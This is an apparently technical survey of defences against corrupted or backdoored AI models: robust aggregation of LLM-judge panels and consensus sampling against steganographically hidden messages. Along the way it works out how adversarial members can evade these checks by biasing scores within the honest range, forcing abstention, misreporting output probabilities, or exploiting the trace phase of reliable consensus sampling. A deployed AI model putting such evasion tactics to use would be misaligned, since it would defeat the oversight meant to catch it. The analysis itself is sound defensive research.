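The corrupted judge moves the geometric median's accuracy score by 1.15 points, more than it moves the mean. If that judge could return 1,000 for accuracy, the mean would rise to 334.67, while the geometric median would stay at 3.15. The geometric median is much better at limiting absurd scores than plausible ones. The coordinate-wise median guarantees that each attribute's score stays within the range of the honest scores as long as the corrupted judges are a minority, so developers who mostly care about this should use it. It also works on other lists of numbers, such as the probabilities that several models give to each answer, though the resulting medians may not add up to one.

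A *trimmed mean* discards some extreme scores and averages the rest. The developer has to decide how many to discard. Discarding too few leaves corrupted scores in the average, and discarding too many throws away honest ones. The usual version removes equally many scores from the top and the bottom. Acharya and colleagues describe a version that removes the scores farthest from the mean, which an adversary can exploit by shifting the mean before the trimming. If three honest judges return 1 and two corrupted ones return 4 and 2, the mean is 1.8. The two scores farthest from it are the 4 and one of the honest 1s, so the trimmed mean is 1.33. Removing the top two and bottom two instead leaves 1.

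### How far a median moves before it breaks down

Even below its breakdown point, a median can still move within the range of the honest scores. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses the median of five judges' harm scores for medical replies. It states that two adversarial judges cannot corrupt the verdict because the result equals the median of the other three scores. This is true if the two corrupted scores fall on opposite sides of the honest ones. If both adversarial judges give the maximum score, the result is the highest honest score.

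Suppose the honest scores in a large panel follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and a corrupted share e of the judges give scores above the resulting median. Half of all scores lie below the median, and these are all honest, so they make up a fraction 1/(2(1 − e)) of the honest scores. The median therefore shifts to the point on the bell curve with that fraction below it.

The second column of the table gives this shift, in standard deviations of the honest scores. The third shows how far above the truth the corrupted scores must be to move the mean by the same amount.

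| Corrupted share | Shift of the median | Corrupted scores that shift the mean equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.59 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.89 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 2.42 |
| 45% | 1.34 | 2.97 |

An adversary who controls 30% of the panel can raise the median by 0.57 standard deviations of the honest scores by submitting scores just over 0.57 standard deviations too high. Nearly 30% of honest scores are at least as high, so no single corrupted score looks suspicious. The same scores would raise the mean by only about 0.17 standard deviations. The median shifts less than the mean only when the corrupted scores are more than 1.89 standard deviations too high. On a 0–4 scale with a true score of 2 and honest scores with a standard deviation of about one point, no score can be more than two standard deviations off, so the mean and median are about equally vulnerable. If the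 standard deviation is half a point, the worst shift is about 0.6 points for the mean and 0.28 points for the median.

No rule has a better worst case than the median here. Acharya and colleagues calculate how far apart two true scores can be while the adversary can still make both produce the same distribution of judges' scores. That distance is twice the median's shift in the table. Any rule must return the same result for both true scores, so it is wrong by at least the median's shift for one of them. Adding judges does not help, because the two distributions would still be identical.

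The median's shift grows without limit, but slowly, as the corrupted share approaches one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves that for n scores, k of them corrupted, the median's error grows no faster than the square root of log(en/(n − 2k)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. When the corrupted share is below a fifth, the corruption adds an error roughly proportional to that share.

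For scores on several attributes, Tukey's halfspace median chooses the point that is most central in every direction. Acharya and colleagues say it has a breakdown point of one half in any number of dimensions, but by the formula in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025), the worst shift becomes infinite at one third when there are two or more attributes. For a corrupted fraction e, the worst shift is the point on the bell curve with a fraction (1 + e)/(2(1 − e)) below it, which is 0.28 standard deviations at 10% and 1.47 at 30%. Tukey's median is also very slow to compute exactly when there are many attributes.

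For the geometric median, Acharya and colleagues use a bound by Minsker. If at least a share 1 − a of the judges' scores lie within distance r of the truth, the geometric median lies within r(1 − a)/√(1 − 2a) of it. With one corrupted judge out of three, that is about 1.15r. The bound depends on how closely the honest judges agree, and it does not shrink as the panel grows. An earlier version of their theorem, which they now call incorrect, had the error falling with the square root of the number of judges. The abstract listed by ICML for *RoPoLL* still gives the old rate. In a simulation with five attributes, 30% corruption and honest scores that varied by 0.3, the geometric median's error levelled off at about 0.29 as they added judges.

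### Corruption that looks like honest disagreement

These rules for judge panels come from distributed learning, in which many computers train one model together. Each computer sends a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters, and a coordinator combines them. To guard against corrupted computers, researchers proposed replacing the plain average with coordinate-wise medians, trimmed means, or Krum, a rule from 2017 that picks the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours.

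*A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that small changes to many parameters can get past such defences. The attack could disrupt training or plant a backdoor, and it evaded every defence that existed at the time. A large number of parameters helps the attacker. If a model has a million parameters, honest gradients that vary by one unit in each are typically about 1,000 units from their centre. A corrupted gradient that differs from the centre by half a unit in every parameter is only 500 units away, so a rule that looks for distant outliers does not flag it.

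A judge panel averages scores on four or five attributes instead of a million parameters. It scores each reply once, so an error in one score does not affect the next. But if a corrupted judge favours one model by half a point on every question of a test, averaging over 1,000 questions removes most of the random error and leaves the bias.

Such a judge would not stand out either. When Acharya and colleagues compared judges with GPT-4's reference scores, the Claude models rated truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points too low, and several small open models rated it too high by a similar amount. A developer could remove a steady bias by calibrating each judge on examples with known scores, but a backdoored judge could still pass that check.

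### Testing the mean against the geometric median

Acharya and colleagues tested both rules with 13 open-weight judges, ranging from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 replies that trained people had scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- HelpSteer 3, where the target is a single score for how much people preferred one of two replies. The paper gives its size as 2,017 samples in one place and 100 in another.
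- UltraFeedback, with 1,000 replies that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5 on four attributes.

The study used four panels of three judges each and replaced individual scores with corrupted ones at rates from 10% to 50%. It measured error by root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), which gives large errors extra weight.

| Type of corruption | Corrupted score | Error of the mean and the geometric median |
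|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Inverted | Mirror image of the reference score | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Bimodal-random | 0 or the maximum on each attribute, at random | 1.45 and 1.18 (HelpSteer 2, 30% corrupted) |
| Cauchy-far | Usually far outside the scale | 4,951 and 9.2 (HelpSteer 2, 40% corrupted) |

The paper's claim of improvements of up to three orders of magnitude is based on the last row, which is weak evidence about a properly built panel. The scores ran from 0 to 4, so clipping them to that range would have kept either rule's error to at most 4 points on each attribute. The geometric median's error of 9.2 is too large to be useful in practice, and the coordinate-wise median did about as well.

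The geometric median failed here because the test often exceeded its breakdown point. When each of three judges is corrupted 40% of the time, at least two are corrupted on 35% of replies. That share falls to 22% at 30% corruption and about 3% at 10%. The geometric median would withstand one fixed corrupted judge more easily, since the other two would be uncorrupted on every reply.

The bimodal-random result is more informative because those scores stay within the scale. The geometric median cut the error by about 19% with the same three judges and no extra computation. This panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, also had a lower error (1.18) than Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters (1.55). But Mistral-Large-3 was also corrupted on 30% of replies, and there were no other judges to offset its corrupted scores.

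When corrupted judges returned zeros or inverted scores, switching to the geometric median gained little. The likelier reason is that these corrupted scores agree with one another, as they would under collusion. Acharya and colleagues instead attribute the result to corrupted scores that happen to average out near the middle of the scale, which doesn't fit a judge that always returns 0. Suppose that, on a panel of three, honest judges are exactly right and all corrupted judges return the same wrong score, at a distance D from the truth. If two judges are corrupted, the geometric median is off by D and the mean by two thirds of D. At a corruption rate r, the average squared error is D²(r + 2r²)/3 for the mean and D²(3r² − 2r³) for the geometric median. The mean does better once r exceeds one in six. At 30%, the root-mean-square errors are 0.40D for the mean and 0.46D for the geometric median.

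In the bimodal-random test, two corrupted judges rarely returned the same scores, so they seldom acted as a bloc, whereas an adversary who controlled them would coordinate their scores.

The mean also did better without corruption. The geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher, and at most 6.4% higher. In another test, the researchers replaced judges' scores with the reference score plus unbiased random noise (standard deviation 0.8). The mean was again slightly better, as theory predicts. All the rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, which implies that the real judges were less accurate than the noisy scores.

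Some corruption in these panels is accidental. When the software could not read a judge's reply, it recorded a zero for every attribute. This affected 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, including 33% of one small judge's scores on the latter. Recording a zero turns a missing score into an extreme one. Leaving the reply out avoids this, but an adversary who can make honest judges' replies unreadable could then reduce the number of honest scores.

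### How many separate opinions a panel contains

Models that learned from similar data tend to err together, so three judges provide fewer than three independent opinions. Acharya and colleagues found that pairs of judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on each of the HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. If every pair of judges' errors has correlation c, averaging n judges reduces random error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges would. Three judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges at a correlation of 0.49 and 1.2 at 0.71. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/c, which is about 2.0 and 1.4 for these two correlations.

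These figures probably make the judges look more redundant than they are. They are correlations between the scores themselves, so two perfect judges would have a correlation of 1 simply because both recognise good replies. A second measure, of whether pairs of judges tended to be close to the reference score on the same replies, gave correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. In the experiments, the error fell sharply as the panel grew from one judge to three, but hardly at all with a fourth.

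Correlation also weakens the theoretical guarantee. Acharya and colleagues prove that, for correlated judges, their error bound holds with at least a certain probability. They acknowledge that for a panel of three this minimum is below zero, so the result guarantees nothing. Minsker's bound still applies whenever enough judges are close to the truth.

The limit of about two independent opinions applies to random error, and it is a poor guide to how many judges a panel needs against an adversary. When all the judges are honest, five may be barely more accurate than three. But two corrupted judges can push the median of three scores outside the range of the honest scores, which they cannot do with a panel of five.

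Robust averages assume that most judges are roughly right, so they don't protect against a bias that most judges share. *From Many Voices to One* instead builds a statistical model with separate hidden variables for a reply's true quality and for the distractions that influence several judges at once.

If the judges share a bias toward leniency, a veto can help. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, majority voting among 14 judges reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges called it invalid reduced it to 2.8%. But the same rule would let four corrupted judges reject any output they chose.

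## Sampling only where models agree: consensus sampling

A panel of judges can mark an answer down only for faults it can detect, and some faults are undetectable. Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or images, can produce such faults. Kalai and colleagues show three images of a horse running through a meadow, one of which encodes a fictitious credit card number. They cite proofs that even the most capable inspector cannot detect such a message by examining the image. Long programs can hide security holes in a similar way.

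The models' probabilities can provide evidence of a hidden message that the image itself does not. An image model that builds pictures from tokens can calculate the probability of a finished picture, just as a language model can for a text. In a talk on his work with colleagues, Adam Kalai pointed out that people cannot look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that picture. A model that hides a message has to favour outputs that carry it, so it gives its own output a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

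*Consensus sampling* returns only outputs that several members could plausibly have written, and abstains if it finds none. It is meant to keep the group's *risk*, the probability of an unsafe output, close to that of its safest members, even if the developer doesn't know which members those are.

### From the mean to the median

If a group returns the answer of a randomly chosen member, the group's risk is the average of its members' risks. A corrupted member can therefore raise that average, just as it can shift a mean of scores.

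The median helps here too. For each possible output, take the median of the members' probabilities, then rescale these medians so that they add up to one. As with scores, a corrupted minority cannot push a median outside the range of the safe members' values. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive the bound

risk of the median ≤ (sum of the safe members' risks) / Δ,

where Δ is the safe members' overlap. To calculate Δ, take the lowest probability that any safe member gives each output, and add these up over all outputs. Identical members have an overlap of 1, and members that never produce the same output have an overlap of 0. The division by Δ appears because the medians add up to at least Δ, so rescaling them can multiply the risk by at most 1/Δ. If three safe members each have a risk of one in a million and their overlap is 0.5, the median's risk is at most six in a million.

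Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from this median, because there are too many possible outputs to calculate it for each. The bound also holds only if a majority of the models are safe.

### The procedure

Consensus sampling avoids both problems by testing one output at a time. The developer chooses s, the number of members assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts.

1. Pick one of the n members at random and let it write an output.
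2. Calculate the probability that each of the n members gives this output. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all n.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise, discard it and start again.
4. After R discarded outputs, abstain.

Suppose a group of three has two safe members and one corrupted member, and s = 2. Outputs A and B are harmless, and U is unsafe.

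| Output | Safe member 1 | Safe member 2 | Corrupted member | Mean of all three | Mean of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 67% |
| U | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0% |

Consensus sampling never returns U, whereas a randomly chosen member would return it a third of the time. But each attempt has only a 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 chance of producing an answer, a number Kalai and colleagues call Z. The group therefore abstains 55% of the time with one attempt and about 9% with four.

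### Why the risk stays low

The proof of the safety guarantee is short.

1. In one attempt, the chance of returning a particular output is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. The chance of drawing it is the mean of all n probabilities. The acceptance ratio divides by that same mean, so the two cancel and leave the mean of the s smallest probabilities.
2. The mean of the s smallest probabilities cannot exceed the mean over any other choice of s members, including the s safest. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one of them in a single attempt is at most the average risk of the s safest members.
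3. R attempts can multiply this chance by at most R.

The result is

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest members).

The proof requires no assumptions about the other members and holds for any set of unsafe outputs. The developer therefore does not need to define "unsafe", which helps when the harm is a message that nobody can see.

The bound is exact in some cases and loose in others. In the example, suppose each safe member gives U a probability of 1%, taken from B. With one attempt, the algorithm returns U 1% of the time, which equals the bound. With four attempts, it returns U 2.0% of the time, while the bound is 4%. Further attempts add little risk, because the risk also cannot exceed a limit of 1/Z times the safe members' average probability for U, or about 2.2% here.

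A guarantee that limits risk to a multiple of the safe models' risk is useful only if their risk is very small. In his talk, Kalai gave the example of models that fail about 5% of the time under attack. A tenfold increase in that rate would make the guarantee nearly worthless. But a safe model is so unlikely to encode a particular 20-digit number by accident that even a millionfold increase in the chance would be harmless. For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, some of which work on many models at once.

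### How corrupted members force abstention

A corrupted member can reduce the chance that the group returns an output by giving that output a low probability. Giving it a high probability cannot raise the chance per attempt above the average probability that the safe members give it. Corrupted members can therefore block outputs much more easily than they can promote them.

The next table keeps the two safe members of the first example and varies the third member's probabilities for A, B and U.

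| Third member (A, B, U) | Z | Abstains, R = 1 | Abstains, R = 4 | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.95 | 5% | under 0.01% | 55% |
| Always writes U (0, 0, 1) | 0.45 | 55% | 9.2% | 56% |
| Always writes A (1, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 25% | 0.4% | 73% |
| Always writes B (0, 1, 0) | 0.70 | 30% | 0.8% | 36% |

The corrupted member cannot make the group output U, but it can cause abstention or change the balance between A and B. Changing the balance matters if the outputs are decisions such as "approve" and "reject". Safe members that are unsure may give the wrong decision a probability of 40%, and a guarantee that only limits its probability to a multiple of 40% is not useful.

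In general, the probability of abstention is exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the mean of the s smallest probabilities, added up over all outputs. Kalai and colleagues prove that if s is more than half of n and at least s members are safe, then

Z ≥ Δ/s.

Here Δ only has to be the overlap among the best-matched f + 1 safe members, where f = n − s. For any output, at most f members can give a probability above the s-th smallest, so any f + 1 members include at least one that gives the s-th smallest probability or less. With a safe majority, we can choose f + 1 members that are all safe, so the s-th smallest probability is at least the lowest probability among them. The mean of the s smallest probabilities is at least 1/s of the s-th smallest, which gives the bound.

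In the example, the safe members' overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so Z is at least 0.45. The member that always writes U lowers Z to that minimum, so no other strategy could cause more abstention. If the overlap were 0.2, Z could fall to 0.1, and the group would then need 22 attempts to bring abstention below 10%. The general bound would allow a risk of up to 22 times the safe members' average, but the 1/Z limit would cap it at ten times.

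Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds but the abstention bound does not. If s corrupted members give zero probability to everything that the others might write, the s smallest probabilities are all zero and the group never answers. For a group of five, the choice of s has these consequences, assuming that the honest members overlap:

| s | Most corrupted members that the risk bound allows | Corrupted members needed to block every answer |
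|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The two numbers always add up to n, so each extra corrupted member that the risk bound covers lowers by one the number needed to silence the group completely. With s = 3, two corrupted members can neither break the risk bound nor silence the group completely.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any given set of members, a rule that abstains less often than consensus sampling must allow a larger worst-case multiple of the safe members' risk. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) therefore changes the goal and requires a group to keep some chance of answering, even if the answer may be risky.

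### How much a hidden message can carry

Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information corrupted members can hide in an answer. They show that whatever the corrupted members do, the result has the same distribution as the outcome of the following game. The safe members write R candidate outputs. The adversary looks at them and either picks one or makes the group abstain.

The adversary thus has R + 1 options, and choosing among them conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits. That is one bit when R = 1 and about 2.3 bits when R = 4. A 20-digit number takes 67 bits, so one answer cannot convey it unless R is about 10²⁰.

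In the game, the corrupted member can influence which of the safe members' answers the group returns, though it cannot write the answer itself. This also explains how it could change the balance between A and B.

### The origin in copyright protection

Vyas, Kakade and Barak developed the underlying technique in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They split the data into two parts so that each work appeared in only one, and trained a model on each part. For every possible output, they took the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescaled these minimums to add up to one.

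A model that has memorised a novel may give a page of it a high probability, but a model that was not trained on the novel gives that page almost none. In one example, two models each reproduce a different memorised work half of the time and otherwise behave identically, and the combined model never reproduces either work.

Vyas and colleagues call a model *k-near access-free* if no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from a model that never saw the work in question. For the combined model, k is at most −log₂ Δ, where Δ is the overlap of the two models. Kalai and colleagues compare this way of combining models to consensus sampling with s = 1.

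They also tested a version that draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects suspicious outputs. To CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they added enough copies of two extra images to make up about 2% of the training data. The filter rejected an image if the full model gave it more than 2^500 times the probability that at least one of the two half-data models did. It removed 3.5% of the generated images, and none of the 2,000 they then sampled matched the copied pictures. A factor of 2^500 is small at this scale, because they estimate that a typical image of this kind has a probability of around 2^(−7,680).

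In the copyright setting, the developer split the data and so knows that, for each work, at least one model has not seen it. Nobody is trying to make the models disagree. Kalai and colleagues have to assume that s members are safe and allow for an adversary that benefits when the group abstains.

### Two tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on random 64-bit strings, with three sources and s = 2. One safe source made every string equally likely. The other safe source set each bit to one with 52% probability. The corrupted source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits at secret positions and chose the remaining bits at random. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5, so the 95% intervals are barely visible on their charts.

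Longer messages appeared in delivered answers less often, and the group abstained less often when it had more attempts. A one-bit message is almost impossible to suppress because an honest string carries it half the time by chance. By the formulas above, the corrupted source raises that share to about 70% of delivered answers. A 16-bit message should appear in only about one delivered answer in 30,000. The two safe sources have an overlap of about 0.87, so for long messages the group should abstain about 56% of the time with one attempt and 6% with five.

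The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that builds images from tokens. Kalai and colleagues gave it 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third used a published steganographic scheme to hide a credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 steganographic images.

The brackets in this table contain 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the abstention rate that (1 − Z)^R predicts.

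| Method | Unsafe | Abstained | Predicted abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random member | 33% (17–53%) | 0% (0–12%) | 0% |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 0% (0–12%) | 37% (20–56%) | 50% |
| Consensus, R = 2 | 0% (0–12%) | 23% (10–42%) | 25% |
| Consensus, R = 3 | 0% (0–12%) | 10% (2–27%) | 12.5% |
| Consensus, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) | 6.3% |

The 33% for a random member follows from the design, since one source in three was corrupted. The results fit the theory, but 30 prompts are too few to distinguish an abstention rate of zero from the predicted 6.3%.

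Kalai and colleagues describe this experiment as a sanity check, and its conditions were very favourable to consensus sampling. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The corrupted source gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero, which made it about as easy to catch as a corrupted source can be.

### Long answers rarely overlap

Two honest models can agree on the substance of an answer yet have almost no overlap, because they word it differently. Small differences in vocabulary or punctuation multiply over a long text.

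Vyas and colleagues measured this for pairs of language models they trained by the same method on separate parts of a collection of web text. For models with 350 million parameters, disagreement averaged 0.228 bits per token, or about 85% overlap on each token. If disagreement is the same at every token, it adds up to 22.8 bits over a 100-token answer, and the guaranteed overlap is only about one in seven million. The true overlap can be higher, because one model may give one token a higher probability than the other model does and the next token a lower one. Disagreement averaged 0.508 bits per token for models with 125 million parameters, so larger models may overlap more, but two sizes are little evidence for a trend.

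With so little overlap, consensus sampling would need millions of attempts to produce one answer, and this computation is a bigger obstacle than the extra risk. The extra risk might still be acceptable for some harms. The larger models' choices carried about 3.2 bits of randomness per token, so a safe model would write a particular 100-token passage with a probability of roughly 2^(−322), which is still negligible when multiplied by seven million.

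Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested consensus sampling on language models they fine-tuned from Qwen, a family of open models. In one test, they trained one member to start every reply with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The group abstained on all 64 requests because neither member would begin a reply with the other's word.

In another test, five of the six members had learned from bad medical advice. With s = 1 and up to 20 attempts, the group answered 89 of 320 medical questions and gave harmful advice in two of those answers. It also answered 97 of 320 questions on other subjects, and none of those answers counted as misaligned.

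The choice of s had a large effect in groups of four. With s = 1, the group answered only two of 80 medical questions when one member was bad, and one of 80 when two or three were. With s = 3 and one bad member, it answered 78, and one of those answers was harmful. This fits the earlier table, because s = 1 lets any single member block an answer. The good result with s = 3 is probably partly because the three good members were trained on the same examples and differed only in their random seed. Members from three different companies would overlap less. The bad members were also not trying to make the group abstain.

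Narang and colleagues look for agreement one token at a time. For each possible next token, their simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any member assigns it, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and samples from the result. A stricter rule keeps only the changes from the original model that all the fine-tuned members share. In the six-member test, both rules produced answers to all 320 medical questions. The simple rule produced harmful advice 22 times, the stricter rule five times, and the original model three times.

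These rules lose much of the safety guarantee. Rescaling raises the probabilities slightly at every token, and the increases multiply. With an average increase of 0.228 bits per token, the simple rule could make an unsafe 100-token text about seven million times as likely as a safe member would. Consensus sampling avoids this by checking the complete answer and abstaining instead of rescaling.

Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap:

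- The group can return short answers of a fixed form, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula, because there are few ways to word them.
- Large models can give hints to a small model that developers trust not to hide anything, and the small model can then write the answer.
- The developer can multiply the chance of accepting each output by up to 2^L, which adds L bits to the possible leakage.

The last suggestion relies on the adversary not knowing what the safe members would write, which is doubtful if they are public models. Overlap and independence also conflict, because models that learned in the same way overlap more but are more likely to share a backdoor.

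### The members' probabilities must be true

The guarantee assumes that the developer can sample from each member and calculate the true probability of any output. This is a strong assumption when a corrupted member may return anything.

Suppose the corrupted member in a group of three always produces an unsafe output, but reports the same tiny probability for it as the safe members do. The acceptance ratio is then one, so the group returns an unsafe answer a third of the time, just as if it had picked a member at random. In the image experiment, the steganographic source could have escaped detection by reporting the ordinary Janus probabilities. This false report would be hard to expose because the steganographic images look like ordinary Janus images to anyone without the secret key.

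A developer who holds the models' weights can prevent this by running each model and making the random draws. With a remote model, the developer can request the probabilities for each next token and then pick the token, so the member cannot secretly choose a different one. A provider that returns finished text and its own probability figures could be lying about either.

Some providers return only the most likely next tokens. Narang and colleagues ran their token-level rules on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6 under this restriction. The simple rule often abstained because the members' shortened lists had no token in common. The stricter rule, which can fall back on the original model when members disagree, worked better. For diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, Vyas and colleagues note that the probability of a finished image is hard to calculate because many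 sequences of steps can lead to it.

### Repeated questions

All of these bounds apply to a single prompt. Over m prompts, the chance of at least one unsafe answer can be up to m times as large. Leakage also adds up, so with R = 4 the bound no longer rules out leaking a 67-bit card number after 29 answers. An adversary can also spread a harm over several answers that are each harmless alone, and a definition of risk based on single outputs does not cover this.

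The copyright version has the same gap. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that near access-freeness gives no guarantee against a user who sends many prompts, and proves that a model can meet the definition and still enable word-for-word copying.

People tend to ask again when the group abstains. Asking the same question three times with R = 4 is equivalent to asking once with R = 12, so the risk bound triples. A corrupted member that can make the group abstain can therefore push users towards a higher R than the developer chose, unless the developer counts retries towards the limit.

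## Answering without abstention: reliable consensus sampling

Corrupted members that cannot make a consensus-sampling group return a harmful answer may still be able to stop it from answering. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, posted on 31 December 2025, Cui, Fu and colleagues tried to remove this weakness with *reliable consensus sampling*. The method makes the same attempts as consensus sampling, but if they all fail, it returns one of the rejected candidates instead of abstaining. The version in the ACL 2026 proceedings, published that July, has nearly the same abstract and adds a link to the code.

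Kalai and colleagues had already proved that no rule that always answers can guarantee a risk below 1/Z times the honest members' average, where Z is the chance that a single attempt produces an answer. If Z is 0.01, the best possible guarantee is a hundred times their average risk. Consensus sampling with no limit on attempts achieves this bound, but it needs 1/Z attempts on average and never finishes if Z is zero. A new method that always answers can be faster, but it cannot guarantee a lower risk in the worst case.

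### Collusion by withholding probability

The collusion that Cui and colleagues study consists of corrupted members giving safe answers a very low probability. To see its effect, take any candidate answer and split the n members' probabilities for it into the s smallest and the n − s largest, where s is the number of members that the developer assumes to be honest. Call the two sums low and high. The chance of acceptance rises with low/high, so consensus sampling accepts an unsafe candidate t more readily than a safe candidate v when

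low(t)/high(t) > low(v)/high(v).

When corrupted members give v almost no probability, they reduce low(v), which shifts the comparison in favour of t. Cui and colleagues conclude that collusion seriously weakens the security of consensus sampling.

That conclusion is too strong, because tilting the comparison does not make t likely to pass. In the earlier example, the corrupted member gave the harmless answers no probability, but the group never accepted the unsafe answer U because low(U) was zero. The risk bound still holds, so this collusion mostly causes more abstention.

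### Five properties

Cui and colleagues set out five requirements for a group of models, most of them adapted from distributed computing:

- *Safety*: while honest members are a majority, the group's risk is at most n times their average risk, plus a negligible amount.
- *Liveness*: the group always keeps the possibility of eventually delivering an answer, even if that answer may be risky.
- *Anti-collusion*: corrupted members can choose any probabilities they like without much effect on the safety of the answer.
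- *Half-resilience*: if honest members turn bad until the two sides are equal, the guarantees lapse, but the group should avoid catastrophic failure in practice.
- *Termination*: the procedure finishes in a finite time.

In cryptography, a quantity is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as a chosen security parameter grows.

The reliable consensus sampling paper credits consensus sampling with only safety and termination, and its own method with all five properties. The claim that consensus sampling lacks anti-collusion is hard to reconcile with that algorithm's risk bound. Consensus sampling does lack liveness, since it may abstain every time.

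### The trace phase

Reliable consensus sampling differs from the original only after the last failed attempt, when it enters what Cui and colleagues call the trace phase.

1. During the R attempts, keep every rejected candidate along with its chance of acceptance.
2. If all R attempts fail, rank the candidates by that chance and shortlist the top s, or all of them if R is smaller than s.
3. For each shortlisted candidate, add up the n − s highest probabilities that members gave it.
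4. Return the candidate with the largest sum.

The last two steps are meant to undo the collusion. If a corrupted member gives a safe answer almost no probability, that probability is among the s smallest values, which the final sum leaves out, so the member cannot veto the answer at that stage.

But a corrupted member can also exploit the same sum with the opposite tactic, by giving an answer a very high probability. Consensus sampling tends to reject an answer that only a few members find very likely, while the final step of the trace phase favors such answers. In a group of three with s = 2, that step returns the shortlisted candidate with the highest probability from any single member.

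Cui and colleagues did not publish a test of this tactic, but we can work out its effect from the algorithm as printed. Suppose a group of three has two honest members and one corrupted member that always writes the same unsafe answer U. The honest members have so many harmless answers to choose from that they never repeat one. The table gives the chance that the group returns U in three cases:

- *Little overlap*: the honest members never write U, and each gives the other's answers a tiny probability.
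- *Full overlap*: the honest members never write U and have identical probabilities for everything.
- *Shared fault*: each honest member writes U one time in a thousand, and they overlap far less than that on everything else.

| Attempts (R) | Little overlap | Full overlap | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 22% | 56% |
| 3 | 26% | 9.3% | 70% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 87% |
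| 10 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 98% |

For comparison, picking a member at random would return U about 33% of the time.

With little overlap, nearly every run reaches the trace phase. Two attempts produce two candidates, and both make the shortlist. The corrupted member assigns U a probability of one, so U wins if either attempt produces it, which happens in 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of runs. Picking a member at random, without using the probabilities, would be safer.

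With five attempts, the shortlist can exclude U. The honest candidates rank above U because they have a tiny chance of acceptance and U has none. U therefore takes one of the two places only if at least four of the five draws were U, which lowers its chance of winning to 4.5%.

A shared fault removes this protection. The honest members now occasionally write U, so its chance of acceptance is 0.3%, higher than that of any harmless candidate. U therefore makes the shortlist every time it comes up, and further attempts only give it more chances to come up. With five attempts, ordinary consensus sampling would return U in about 0.5% of runs and abstain in almost all the others.

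Something like this could happen in practice. Two honest models can overlap very little on long texts, so even a rare fault that they share may be their strongest agreement. No single long text would have a probability of one in a thousand, but a corrupted member could get a similar effect by imitating the harmful answers of a public model. It would also benefit from keeping its answers short, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability and so puts it at a disadvantage in the final comparison.

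### Is the extra risk negligible?

The safety proof adds up two ways of returning an unsafe answer. Either the group accepts one during the R attempts, where the consensus sampling bound applies, or it enters the trace phase and returns one there. This gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the honest members) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where (1 − Z)^R is the chance of entering the trace phase and ρ is the chance that the trace phase then returns an unsafe answer. To get from this to the stated safety property, Cui and colleagues limit R to at most n and argue that the second term is negligible.

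The proof uses only the fact that ρ lies between zero and one, so the bound would be the same if the trace phase always returned its most dangerous candidate. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer this way of choosing a candidate over any other. All the protection has to come from entering the trace phase very rarely.

A Z above zero isn't enough for that. The table shows how many attempts it takes to bring the chance of entering the trace phase below one in a thousand or one in a million.

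| Z | Attempts for under 1 in 1,000 | Attempts for under 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 1,375 |

Since R cannot exceed n, the stated bound could not apply to groups smaller than these. A developer with five models and a Z of 0.1 would enter the trace phase at least 59% of the time.

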